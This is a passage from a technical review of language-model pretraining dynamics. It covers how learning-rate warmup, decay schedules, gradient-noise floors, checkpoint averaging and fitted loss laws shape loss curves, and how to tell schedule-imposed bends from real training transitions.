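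Whether sharpness appears to rise or fall at the very start of training depends on which kind of sharpness researchers measure and when they start measuring. Zhou and colleagues note that ordinary sharpness is extremely low at initialisation and jumps after the first update. Their curves begin after that jump, but a plot that includes step zero shows a rise before the fall. Kalra and Barkeshli also found that standard transformers start in a flat region, as measured by ordinary sharpness.

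Sharpness is therefore a poor marker of developmental stages. For much of a run, it stays close to a limit set by the learning rate, and halving the rate doubles that limit. The schedule alone would make sharpness rise when decay begins.

Sharpness is more useful for diagnosing instability. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) tracked preconditioned sharpness step by step in models with billions of parameters. It surged mainly during warmup, at the same time as loss instabilities, and was higher in deeper networks. Their remedy is to start with some layers switched off and activate them gradually once the learning rate has peaked. For a run trained this way, each activation belongs on the list of imposed events.

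### How long warmup should last

If early sharpness limits the learning rate, a higher peak should need a longer warmup. Zhou and colleagues found that the warmup length with the lowest validation loss grew in proportion to the peak from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{-8}$, where it reached 1,024 steps. At a peak of $2^{-7}$, the same trend would have given 2,048 steps, but the best length was still 1,024.

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* adds the length of the run. The study covers Llama-type models of 60, 100 and 350 million parameters, with peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.008 and warmups from zero to 64,000 steps. After warmup the rate stayed constant, so the researchers could compare warmups at any point in a run of 128,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens. These are the best warmups they measured for the 60-million-parameter model:

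| Peak learning rate | Best warmup if training stops at 8,000 steps | At 32,000 steps | At 128,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 768 | 1,500 |
| 0.005 | 768 | 4,000 | 30,000 |

The best runs overall had peak learning rates of 0.004 or 0.005 and spent 23% to 39% of training in warmup. Those warmups took far more steps than the 500 to 8,000 used for recent large models, or the 1,024 that Zhou and colleagues used at a similar peak. But Zhou and colleagues' batches held 60 times as many tokens, so the warmups were closer in length when measured in tokens. Their best lasted 8 billion tokens and the best here lasted 4 to 7 billion, though two studies are too few to establish a rule.

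Avoiding failure explains only part of this, because the shortest warmup that trains successfully is often far shorter than the best one. The one-weight formula suggests why. Each step multiplies the loss along a direction by $(1-\eta h)^2$. If $\eta h$ is 1.99 at the peak learning rate, a step at that rate leaves 98% of the loss in place. During warmup $\eta h$ passes through smaller values, and steps where it is near 1 remove almost all of the loss. The geometric mean of the fraction left by each warmup step is about 14%. In flat directions warmup only slows learning, so a long warmup slows progress early but helps later, when the remaining error lies mostly in the sharp directions.

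The loss curves of two healthy runs can therefore cross long after both have finished warming up, with the longer-warmup run having the higher loss at first and the lower loss later. Someone who saw only the curves might think that one model had reached a new stage. The differences are real but small. In million-step runs of the 100-million-parameter model, a peak learning rate of 0.005 gave a loss of 3.322 with 1,000 steps of warmup and 3.303 with about 450,000. A peak of 0.0005 with 1,000 steps of warmup gave 3.311.

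### Testing an early plateau

To test whether warmup causes a plateau, trainers can vary the warmup length and the peak learning rate separately, keeping the data order and initial weights the same. The test takes fairly little compute because it needs only the start of the run. For the largest K2-Horizon model, repeating the 4,500 warmup steps would take 1% of the steps in its main phase.

Since a longer warmup can delay intrinsic transitions too, how far the plateau moves is more informative than whether it moves. Suppose the plateau starts at step $t^*$, during a linear warmup of $T_w$ steps to a peak of $\eta_{\max}$. If it starts when the learning rate reaches a fixed limit $\eta^*$, then

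$$t^*=T_w\,\frac{\eta^*}{\eta_{\max}} .$$

If it starts once the model has made a fixed amount of progress, measured by a cumulative learning rate of $S^*$, then

$$t^*=\sqrt{\frac{2\,T_w S^*}{\eta_{\max}}} .$$

| What starts the plateau | Double the warmup | Double the peak | Double both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate reaches a fixed limit | Step doubles | Step halves | No change |
| Fixed amount of progress | Step grows by 41% | Step falls by 29% | No change |
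| End of warmup | Step doubles | No change | Step doubles |

For example, if a plateau occurs at step 400 of a 1,000-step warmup, extending the warmup to 2,000 steps should move it to step 800 if a fixed limit on the learning rate causes it, or to about step 566 if it depends on cumulative training progress. Doubling both the warmup length and the peak learning rate leaves the schedule unchanged until the shorter warmup ends, so the two runs should be identical up to that point, and only a plateau tied to the end of warmup would move.

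These predictions are approximate because sharpness falls during training. With a longer warmup, the limit has more time to rise before the learning rate reaches it, so the plateau may come later than predicted, shrink or disappear.

If the plateau disappears with a longer warmup or a lower peak, and the models have the same abilities later on, it was imposed. If it persists in every run at a similar cumulative learning rate, it may mark an intrinsic transition, and the next step is to look for a matching change inside the model. If removing it also leaves the model without some ability, the transition is schedule-dependent. Small differences in later loss don't show this, because warmup length alone can produce them. (Warmup can also shift the formation of induction heads, as the section on changing the schedule explains.)

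Two further checks test directly whether instability causes the plateau. Trainers can measure the critical sharpness as the plateau begins, and if the learning rate is well below $\eta_c$, instability is an unlikely cause. They can also keep the schedule and change how Adam starts. Kalra and Barkeshli set Adam's average of squared gradients to the first squared gradient instead of zero and left out the usual correction for the zero start. This lowered the initial preconditioned sharpness and prevented the large early spikes. The change also makes the first steps smaller, like a short automatic warmup, so a delay in the plateau is not evidence that instability caused it.

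The early learning of word frequencies is easy to mistake for an effect of warmup. A new model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens its loss starts near $\ln 32{,}000\approx10.4$ nats. One of the first things it learns is how common each token is. A model that knows only these frequencies $p_v$, and ignores the context, can't get below

$$-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v .$$

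If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, a rough approximation for real text, this floor is about 7.3 nats. The loss can flatten near it until the model begins to use the preceding tokens. This often happens during warmup, and a longer warmup delays it.

The level of the loss helps to tell the two apart. A plateau caused by token frequencies should stay near the same loss in every run, however long the warmup, and have no spike before it. Trainers can calculate this loss for their own data by counting tokens, and can check whether the model's predictions at the plateau match the token frequencies and hardly change with context. A plateau that passes these checks and still appears with a longer warmup probably reflects what the model has learned so far, even if its timing depends on the schedule.

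## Why the loss falls when the learning rate decays

The loss drops sharply at the end of a WSD run, as the learning rate decays. Much of this drop requires no new learning. Each gradient comes from a random batch of text, so the weights jitter around the best nearby values instead of settling there. This jitter adds to the loss, and it shrinks as the learning rate falls.

### The noise floor

Take the one-weight loss from the previous section, $L(w)=\tfrac12hw^2$, and suppose that the gradient measured at each step is $hw_t+\xi_t$. The noise $\xi_t$ averages zero, has variance $s^2$ and is independent from step to step. Gradient descent then gives

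$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,w_t-\eta\,\xi_t .$$

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second knocks it away again. The variance $V_t$ of the weight follows

$$V_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)^2\,V_t+\eta^2s^2 .$$

At a constant learning rate the variance settles where $V_{t+1}=V_t$, which gives $V=\eta s^2/\big(h(2-\eta h)\big)$. The average excess loss is $\tfrac12hV$, or

$$E=\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta h)}\approx\frac{\eta s^2}{4}\quad\text{when } \eta h \text{ is small.}$$

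This is the noise floor, and further training at the same learning rate doesn't bring the loss below it. The curvature $h$ almost cancels out because a steeper direction keeps the weight closer to the minimum, but each unit of distance increases the loss more. Curvature has a large effect only near the stability limit of $\eta h=2$, where the floor rises to 20 times the small-step value at $\eta h=1.9$.

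For example, suppose there are 400 directions with $h=100$ and $s^2=1$. At a learning rate of 0.001, each direction adds $0.001/3.8$ nats to the loss, so together they add 0.105 nats. At 0.0001, they add 0.010 nats. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore lowers the loss by 0.095 nats, even though the model is still near the same minimum.

The floor is still proportional to the learning rate under Adam. Where noise dominates the gradient, Adam divides each step by roughly $s$, so the floor becomes about $\eta s/4$ (ignoring momentum).

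After the learning rate drops to 0.0001, the loss takes time to reach its new floor. The remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $(1-\eta h)^2$ per step, so it halves in about 35 steps when $h=100$ but takes about 3,500 when $h=1$. Hu and colleagues found that very short decays do worse, and this delay may be one reason. Cutting the rate straight to zero would leave the weights where the last step put them, with all the noise still present.

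### The river valley

The noise floor applies to directions in which the weights have already reached the bottom. In other directions the loss may slope gently downwards for the whole run. Wen combines the two in a picture of the loss as a steep valley with a river along its floor. The simplest example has one steep direction $x$ and one gently sloping direction $y$:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12hx^2-cy .$$

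Each step moves the weights by $\eta c$ along $y$ and lowers the loss by $\eta c^2$. With $n$ steep directions instead of one, the expected loss after $t$ steps is roughly

$$L_0-c^2S(t)+\frac{n\,\eta_t s^2}{4},$$

where $S(t)$ is the cumulative learning rate. Wen calls the part that depends on progress down the valley the river component, and the part due to jitter on its sides the hill component. A high learning rate speeds up the first and raises the second. (Fitted loss laws, covered in the next section, have a similar form.)

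To continue the example, suppose that at a learning rate of 0.001 the river component falls by 0.001 nats every 1,000 steps. If training continues at that learning rate for 10,000 more steps, the loss falls by 0.010 nats. If the learning rate instead decays linearly to 0.0001 over those steps, the river component falls by only 0.0055 nats, but the hill component falls by 0.095 nats. The total loss therefore falls about ten times as much with decay, even though the model has travelled little more than half as far down the valley.

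Wen's proofs for more general landscapes assume that there is a curve, the river, on which the gradient always points along the flattest direction. They also assume that all other directions are clearly steeper and that the river turns only slowly. For training with noise, the proof also requires a straight river and noise that acts only across it. The resulting hill component is $(n/2)\,\eta s^2$, twice the small-step value above, but the argument only requires it to be proportional to the learning rate.

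No one can check these assumptions directly in a space of millions of weights, so Wen tested one of their consequences. If two checkpoints from the constant phase sit at random places on the valley's sides, a point between them should be lower than both. Averaging two independent deviations halves their variance, so in the example the noise adds 0.053 nats at the midpoint, compared with 0.105 at either end. Wen trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and found that the loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between its weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. In a second run, the learning rate decayed over the same 5 billion tokens, and the loss fell steadily from the start of the corresponding line to its end.

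Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, reproduced both shapes in a 160-million-parameter language model and in a 334,000-parameter network that classifies small images. They also found that the loss had higher curvature along the weights' main direction of movement early in the decay than along their main direction late in the constant phase, as the picture requires. The picture's main features are therefore not specific to language or to transformers.

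The dip between checkpoints is good evidence that the weights jitter across steep directions, but noisy weights in any bowl would produce such a dip, even without a river. The shape of the loss curve isn't specific to a river valley either. Belloni and colleagues point to earlier work in which a bound from convex optimisation, which involves no valley, closely matched the loss curve of a WSD run. The choice between the two accounts matters little for telling stages apart, because under both, the falling learning rate causes the late drop.

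Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) provide more direct pictures in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. They trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps and studied only the 6,600-step decay that followed. Their plots show the loss over a plane in weight space. One axis runs from the last checkpoint before the decay to the final model, and the other follows ten ordinary optimiser steps. Early in the decay, a valley runs along the first axis and the optimiser steps go almost straight across it. The valley is fainter halfway through the decay, and by the end only a basin is left.

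They also compared decays of different shapes. The validation loss closely followed the shape of the learning rate, as expected if most of the drop comes from a falling noise floor, but the final losses differed. They then repeated each decay with the data in different orders and averaged the weights of the resulting models. The gap between the averaged model's loss and that of a reference trained for longer measures the bias, which is how far the decay still had to go. The extra loss of the individual models over the averaged one measures the variance, which is how widely they scatter. Decays that kept the learning rate high for longer had less bias and more variance. Shapes in between gave the best results, such as the square-root decay and a linear decay that starts at 70% of the constant rate. The final loss therefore depends on both how much noise a decay removes and how much progress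 the model makes during it.

### The same effect under a cosine schedule

A cosine schedule removes the same noise, but gradually. The following table uses the small-step value of 0.1 nats at the peak learning rate and assumes that the noise adjusts to changes in the learning rate without lag. The WSD schedule decays linearly over the last 10% of steps, and both schedules end at zero.

| Share of the run completed | Loss from noise, WSD | Loss from noise, cosine |
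|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 75% | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| 95% | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Halfway through, the cosine run appears 0.05 nats better for this reason alone, although its cumulative learning rate is only 82% of the other run's. Between 25% and 75% of training, the noise contribution to its loss falls by 0.07 nats without producing a bend in the loss curve. The difference in loss between two cosine checkpoints therefore always reflects both learning and noise reduction. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) makes a related point when explaining its choice of WSD, noting that the learning rate has already partly decayed at an intermediate checkpoint of a cosine run.

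By the end, the cosine run has accumulated about half as much learning rate as the WSD run. The two still end with similar losses, although WSD would be far ahead if progress depended only on cumulative learning rate. WSD does finish ahead when its decay is long enough. In the LLM-jp team's trials of 500,000 steps, long WSD decays beat cosine in both loss and benchmark scores. Cumulative learning rate is a useful measure of progress within a run, but not a reliable way to rank runs with different schedules.

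### Does decay reveal progress or change what the model learns?

If the loss dropped only because decay removed noise, the decay would reveal progress the model had already made and would not mark a new stage in its learning. Alternatively, the model may learn something from training at a low learning rate, or change in some other lasting way.

Wen's experiments with raising the learning rate after a decay favour the first view. They used models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, decayed the learning rate at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and returned it to its full value straight after each of the first two decays. At all three points, the loss was either lower than that of a separate cosine run planned for exactly that length or within 0.006 nats of it. Judging by the loss alone, the mid-training decays did no lasting damage and gave the models nothing that the cosine runs lacked.

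The drop is not spread evenly over the text, however. Wen built an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. In some cities nearly everyone has the same name, so the next word is almost certain, while in others it is a guess. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of name $j$ in city $i$, the total curvature of that city's loss at the optimum is

$$U_i=1-\sum_jP_{ij}^2 .$$

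A city where 95% of people have one name and 5% have another has $U=0.095$, and a city with ten equally common names has $U=0.9$. For this kind of model, $U_i$ is also the total variance of the gradient noise at the optimum. By the formula for the noise floor, the city with ten names therefore has more than nine times as much excess loss, so decaying the learning rate should reduce its loss more.

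Wen checked this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentences in the artificial language, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay. The decayed model's advantage grew with the uncertainty of the city's names, with a rank correlation of 0.388, but it was slightly worse on the nearly certain names. So the constant phase is better for near-certain continuations, which in real text include many facts, while the decay improves the probabilities the model assigns when several continuations are possible.

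This is a change in what the model can do, and a test of calibrated guessing would detect it. But we would also expect this change from the noise floor, so it isn't evidence that the model learns anything new at a low learning rate. The correlation is moderate and comes from fine-tuning on artificial sentences rather than pretraining on real text.

Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence of a lasting change. In *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 1- and 8-billion-parameter models with several schedules, including warmup-stable-only, which never decays the learning rate. They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of instructions, trying a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates for each. The table compares the model without decay with the best decayed model on each measure.

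| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning (nats) | Average score after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with midtraining | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with midtraining | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, then midtraining | +0.055 | +1.4 |

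In all six comparisons, the model without decay had the higher loss but scored better after fine-tuning. The gains are small, and benchmark averages are noisy. Before fine-tuning, two 1-billion-parameter models with nearly the same cosine schedule differed by 2.4 points, although their losses were only 0.003 nats apart. Still, the same result in all six comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance.

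Yano and colleagues attribute the result to curvature. The decayed models ended in regions two to three times as sharp, measured by the sum of all curvatures, and sharper models scored lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71). But as the previous section explained, sharpness rises whenever the learning rate falls, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between decayed and undecayed models.

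Another explanation, based on the river valley picture, is that even the fine-tuning result mostly reflects progress made before fine-tuning. The model without decay has travelled further down the valley, and fine-tuning removes the noise anyway if it ends at a low learning rate.

The evidence on loss suggests that decay mainly reveals progress the model has already made. Decay also changes the model in ways that affect how well it learns from later training. None of these studies shows an ability that appears only because the learning rate fell. Dremov and colleagues looked for changes in the model's internal features during the decay but reached no useful conclusion, so such an ability may still exist.

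### Testing a boundary with decay branches

If the loss bends while the learning rate is constant, the model may have started to learn faster or only become less noisy. To tell which, researchers can take several checkpoints from before and after the bend, run the same short learning-rate decay from each, and compare the final losses. The decay removes most of the noise, so plotting each final loss against the training step of its starting checkpoint shows the model's progress more clearly.

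Suppose the trainers in the earlier example had doubled the batch size halfway through the constant phase. With plain gradient descent, this halves $s^2$ and reduces the loss from noise from 0.105 to 0.053 nats, producing a bend in the training curve that looks like sudden progress. If every decay branch uses the same batch size, all the branches end with the same noise, and the bend disappears from their final losses. It would remain if the model had really begun to learn faster at that point.

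The test works only if every branch has the same length, decay shape, final learning rate and batch size, and trains on the same text in the same order. None of the checkpoints can have seen that text before. The optimiser's averaging constants must also match, because Dremov and colleagues found that changing them during the decay could affect the final loss as much as changing the decay's shape.

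Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, ran such a series on a model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for any one token. They started decays of 100 billion tokens from the checkpoints at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens. The five branches used 500 billion tokens in total, or 5% of the main run. That is a manageable amount of extra training, but branches 2 trillion tokens apart give only very rough dates. Dating one boundary more precisely would require more branches around it.

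*Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) also branched repeatedly from one constant-rate run, but made each decay 10% of the total length up to that point. That suits a comparison of finished models. To date a boundary, researchers should keep the decay length fixed, because a longer decay trains the model more as well as removing more noise.

A bad starting checkpoint can produce a false boundary. In one of Wen's runs, a decay that began just after a loss spike ended with a loss about 0.02 nats higher than one that began at a quieter moment. The model in the example above needs 20,000 steps of ordinary training to lower its loss by that much. Repeating a branch from a neighbouring checkpoint would reveal the problem.

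Decay branches can't show whether an ability was already present. If a skill is missing from the checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens but appears in its decay branch, noise may have hidden it, or the model may have learned it during the 100 billion tokens of decay. A control branch trained on the same text at a constant learning rate shows what the extra training contributes, but not whether the low learning rate removed noise or helped the model learn something new. Distinguishing these two effects requires a way to reduce noise without lowering the learning rate.

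### Averaging checkpoints at a constant learning rate

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, all from training at the full learning rate, reduces the noise without any decay. If the checkpoints' deviations are independent, an average of $K$ checkpoints has $1/K$ of the noise variance, so four checkpoints would reduce the 0.105 nats in the example to 0.026. If the supposed boundary appears in a series of such averages, no decay was needed to produce it.

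Tian and colleagues derived how closely averaging imitates decay. Let $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ be successive checkpoints and $g_i$ the total update between $\theta_{i-1}$ and $\theta_i$, so that $\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-g_i$. An average with weights $c_j$ that sum to one is then

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j .$$

Each update's weight in the average is the total weight of the checkpoints after it. With four equally weighted checkpoints, the three updates between them count for 75%, 50% and 25%, as in a linear decay. Setting the checkpoint weights to $c_j=w_j-w_{j+1}$ imitates other decay shapes. The imitation is imperfect because each smaller step in a real decay changes where the model computes its next gradient, whereas an average only reweights steps already taken. This difference is useful for the test, since anything a model learns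 only at a low learning rate should be missing from the average.

In Tian and colleagues' long training run, averages of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens were compared at five points with branches in which the learning rate was actually decayed, and the benchmark scores matched closely at all five. Averaging checkpoints within a decay, or starting a decay from an average, gave no further gain. This suggests that averaging and decay remove the same noise, and it is among the best evidence that decay mostly reveals what the model has already learned.

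The match is less exact for the loss. In a later comparison on high-quality data, averaging gave better benchmark scores than decay (63.95 against 62.67 on average) but a higher loss (0.697 nats against 0.675). The averaged weights may still contain some noise, or the decay may have done more than remove noise. Judging a boundary by the loss alone is also risky, because the model with the higher loss did better on most tasks.

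Meterez and colleagues found an even closer match in small models. They trained at a constant learning rate and kept a running average of the weights, with a half-life of 4% of the steps taken so far. For a model of 150 million parameters, with settings chosen early in the run, the averaged model's loss stayed within about 0.005 nats of separately tuned cosine runs as the training length grew eightfold. They also raised the batch size from 256 to 4,096 sequences, which removes most of the gradient noise. The averaged constant-rate run then generally beat cosine decay at all but the shortest length. This fits the noise account, in which a low learning rate helps less when the gradients have little noise.

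Averaged checkpoints lag behind training because they include older weights. With four equally weighted checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart, the weights are on average 37.5 billion tokens old, and a sudden transition appears late and spread over 75 billion tokens. If the river bends within that window, the average may also land on the valley's side and have a higher loss than any single checkpoint.

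The harm from this lag is easiest to see when little noise is left to remove. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, averaged the last checkpoints of small models whose learning rate had already fallen to 5% of its peak. The full average was slightly worse than the last checkpoint, but moving the last checkpoint's weights 40% of the way towards the average made it slightly better. They also found that ending at 15% of the peak instead of 5% made the last checkpoint worse but the partly averaged model better. Comparing single checkpoints can therefore favour a different schedule than comparing averages.

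The spacing between the averaged checkpoints also matters. At a learning rate of 0.001, a deviation in a direction with $h=1$ takes about 1,000 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$, so checkpoints 100 steps apart share most of their noise in that direction, and averaging them removes little of it. Wider spacing removes more noise but increases the lag. Comparing several window lengths helps test whether a boundary is real, since a real one should stay in the same place after the dates are corrected for the lag.

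Used together, the two tests narrow down the cause of a bend in a constant-rate phase:

| Single checkpoints | Averages | Ends of decay branches | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | No bend | No bend | A change in the noise |
| Bend | Bend | Bend | A change in the model's progress |
| No bend | Bend | Bend | Progress that noise had hidden |
| No bend | No bend | Bend | Something that may need a low learning rate |

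In the first case, the list of imposed events will often contain the cause, such as a larger batch. If it doesn't, the norm of the weights is worth checking. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* that the loss depends mainly on the learning rate divided by this norm. When runs had the same ratio but very different learning rates, their losses differed by a few thousandths of a nat on average, less than the losses of runs that differed only in their random seed. If the norm grows by 25% while the learning rate stays constant, the ratio falls by 20%, much as it would during a learning-rate decay.

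Only one of these patterns, a bend in the last column alone, points to a schedule-dependent transition. It is weak evidence unless the change is also absent with other averaging windows and in the constant-rate control. A bend in all three columns rules out noise as the main cause, but new data could still explain it, because a model that starts to learn from better text improves in single checkpoints, averages and decay branches.

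## Predicting the loss from the schedule and examining what is left

Decay branches and averages need extra training or a good stock of checkpoints. A cheaper method needs only the loss curve and the schedule. Researchers predict the loss $\hat L(t)$ that a smoothly improving model would have under that learning-rate schedule, subtract it from the measured loss and look for structure in the residual

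$$r(t)=L(t)-\hat L(t).$$

Researchers can predict the loss from the schedule using a loss law, a formula with a few constants that they fit to measured curves. Subtracting the predicted loss from the measured loss should remove any bend that comes only from the schedule and leave changes that the schedule doesn't explain, for example a step down. How much this residual can show depends on how accurate the law is and which curves they fitted it to.

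### A law with one term for decay

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed

$$L(s)=L_0+A\,S_1^{-\alpha}-C\,S_2,$$

$$S_1=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i,\qquad S_2=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}.$$

$S_1$ is the cumulative learning rate, so the first two terms describe a slow power-law improvement towards $L_0$. The third term is the extra drop from lowering the learning rate. The easiest way to compute $S_2$ is to keep a running total, $m_i=\lambda m_{i-1}+(\eta_{i-1}-\eta_i)$, and add it to $S_2$ at every step. With $\lambda=0.999$, a cut of size $\delta$ raises $m$ by $\delta$, and that contribution then fades by 0.1% per step. $S_2$ therefore keeps growing for a few thousand steps after the cut, eventually gaining a total of $1{,}000\,\delta$. When the learning rate rises again, the differences are negative and the predicted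 loss goes up.

The fading memory accounts for the loss's delayed response to changes in the learning rate. Tissue and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly over 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps and then raised it over 5,000 steps. The validation loss kept falling for some time after the learning rate began to rise, and the delay was longer after steeper cuts. Changing Adam's averaging constant for squared gradients from 0.95 to 0.999 made almost no difference, so the optimiser's memory is not the cause. They did not identify the cause, but gradient noise that takes time to die away, as described in the previous section, would produce this delay.

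The formula reproduces the pattern. If the learning rate falls from 0.0002 to zero over 1,000 steps and then climbs back over 5,000, $S_2$ peaks about 1,400 steps after the learning rate reaches zero. If the fall takes only 100 steps, the peak comes about 1,750 steps after that point. A bend that appears a thousand steps after a change in the learning rate can therefore still be an effect of that change.

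To fit the constants, the team trained a 594-million-parameter model for 20,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a cosine schedule. They then predicted the loss of 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit, including one that repeatedly lowered and raised the learning rate. The mean error was about 0.2%. In another test, they fitted 30,000-step runs and predicted the decay at the end of a 350,000-step run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They also matched the published curves of OLMo-1B and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, but those are weaker tests because the law was fitted to the same curves.

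### A worked prediction

The main fit was $L_0=2.628$, $A=0.429$, $\alpha=0.550$ and $C=0.411$, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and $\lambda=0.999$. Take a run with 18,000 steps at the peak and a linear decay to zero over the next 2,000. (Tissue and colleagues treat warmup as if the learning rate had been at its peak from the first step, so the 18,000 include it.)

At step 18,000, $S_1=18{,}000\times0.0002=3.6$ and $S_2=0$. The loss is $2.628+0.429\times3.6^{-0.55}=2.628+0.212=2.840$ nats.

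During the decay the average learning rate is 0.0001, so $S_1$ grows by 0.2 to 3.8. Each of the $n=2{,}000$ steps lowers the learning rate by $\delta=10^{-7}$. Summing the running totals gives

$$S_2=\frac{\delta}{1-\lambda}\left[n-\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda^{n})}{1-\lambda}\right]=10^{-4}\,(2{,}000-999\times0.8648)=0.1136 .$$

| Point in the run | $S_1$ | $A\,S_1^{-\alpha}$ | $S_2$ | $C\,S_2$ | Predicted loss |
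|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 18,000 | 3.60 | 0.2121 | 0 | 0 | 2.840 |
| Step 19,000, halfway through the decay | 3.75 | 0.2074 | 0.0368 | 0.0151 | 2.820 |
| Step 20,000, decay finished | 3.80 | 0.2059 | 0.1136 | 0.0467 | 2.787 |
| Step 20,000, no decay | 4.00 | 0.2001 | 0 | 0 | 2.828 |

The decay reduces slow progress by 0.006 nats but separately lowers the loss by 0.047, so the run ends 0.041 nats below the one without decay. If the measured loss at step 20,000 were 2.787, the residual would be zero, and the sharp drop on the plot would need no explanation beyond the schedule. If it were 2.76 instead, 0.027 nats would remain unexplained.

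The example also shows a flaw in the law. If the learning rate stays at zero after step 20,000, the weights can't change, but the running total $m$ has not yet decayed, so the predicted loss falls by a further 0.036 nats. Tissue and colleagues noticed the problem and tried weighting $S_2$ by the current learning rate, but the fits barely changed and they kept the simpler form.

### The Multi-Power Law

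Luo and colleagues built their law from experiments that cut the learning rate once. They start by comparing a run with a constant-rate run that has reached the same cumulative learning rate. The constant-rate run's loss follows a power law, and the difference between the two losses is the effect of decay.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues trained for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and then dropped it to 0.00009. The gap between the two runs grew from zero to about 0.09 nats and levelled off. Its final size was roughly proportional to the size of the cut. How quickly it got there depended mainly on the new learning rate, and the length of training before the cut hardly mattered. A schedule with a series of small cuts showed the same pattern at each one, so they added up the contributions of all the cuts:

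$$L(t)=L_0+A\,\big(S_1(t)+S_W\big)^{-\alpha}-B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\;G\!\left(\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)\right),$$

$$S_k(t)=\sum_{\tau=k}^{t}\eta_\tau,\qquad G(x)=1-(cx+1)^{-\beta}.$$

Here $t$ counts steps from the end of warmup, and $S_W$ is the cumulative learning rate of the warmup. The first two terms give the predicted loss for a constant-rate run. In the sum, $B(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)$ is the drop in loss that the cut at step $k$ will eventually produce, and $G$ is the fraction of that drop reached by step $t$, rising from 0 to 1. $S_k(t)$ is the cumulative learning rate since the cut. Because $G$ depends on $S_k(t)$ rather than the number of steps, the predicted loss stops falling when the learning rate reaches zero. The factor $\eta_k^{-\gamma}$ makes the speed at which $G$ rises depend on the new learning rate.

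The fitted $B$ was 446 for a model of 25 million parameters and 614 for one of 400 million, so cutting the learning rate by 0.0001 eventually lowers the loss by 0.045 to 0.061 nats. In Tissue and colleagues' fit, the same cut lowers the loss by $0.411\times1{,}000\times0.0001=0.041$ nats. This rough agreement is reassuring because the two teams used different models and peak learning rates.

Luo and colleagues fitted the law's seven constants separately for each model size, using three runs: a constant and a cosine run of 24,000 steps each, and a 16,000-step run with a single cut in the learning rate. They then tested the law on schedules not used in the fit: WSD with linear and with exponential decay, two other single-cut schedules, and constant and cosine runs three times as long as the fitted ones. They ran the same tests on Tissue and colleagues' law.

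| Model | Mean error, Tissue and colleagues' law (nats) | Mean error, Multi-Power Law (nats) | $R^2$, Tissue and colleagues' law | $R^2$, Multi-Power Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters | 0.0047 | 0.0039 | 0.9904 | 0.9975 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 | 0.9959 | 0.9982 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 | 0.9962 | 0.9971 |

The average improvement is modest, but the two laws differ most during decay, which is where someone checking a late boundary will look. For a linear decay, Tissue and colleagues' law predicts that the loss will fall faster and faster, but Luo and colleagues found that the real curve doesn't bend that way. In the worked example, the predicted loss falls by 0.020 nats in the first half of the decay and 0.033 in the second. If the true loss fell evenly between the same endpoints, the residual would be −0.007 nats halfway through and return to zero by the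 end, so the model would appear to have learned something early in the decay and then lost it.

A harder test is to use an optimiser to find the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, since the search will exploit any error in the law. Luo and colleagues found a schedule this way that looked like WSD, and in real training its loss was more than 0.02 nats lower than the cosine schedule's. They also proved that the same search with Tissue and colleagues' law ends in a degenerate schedule.

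### What later laws add

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a law of this type from theory. They studied a simple model that learns weights on fixed features, and found that the loss has the form

$$L_k=L_\infty+S(t_k)+\sum_{j=0}^{k}K(t_k-t_j)\,\eta_j^2 ,$$

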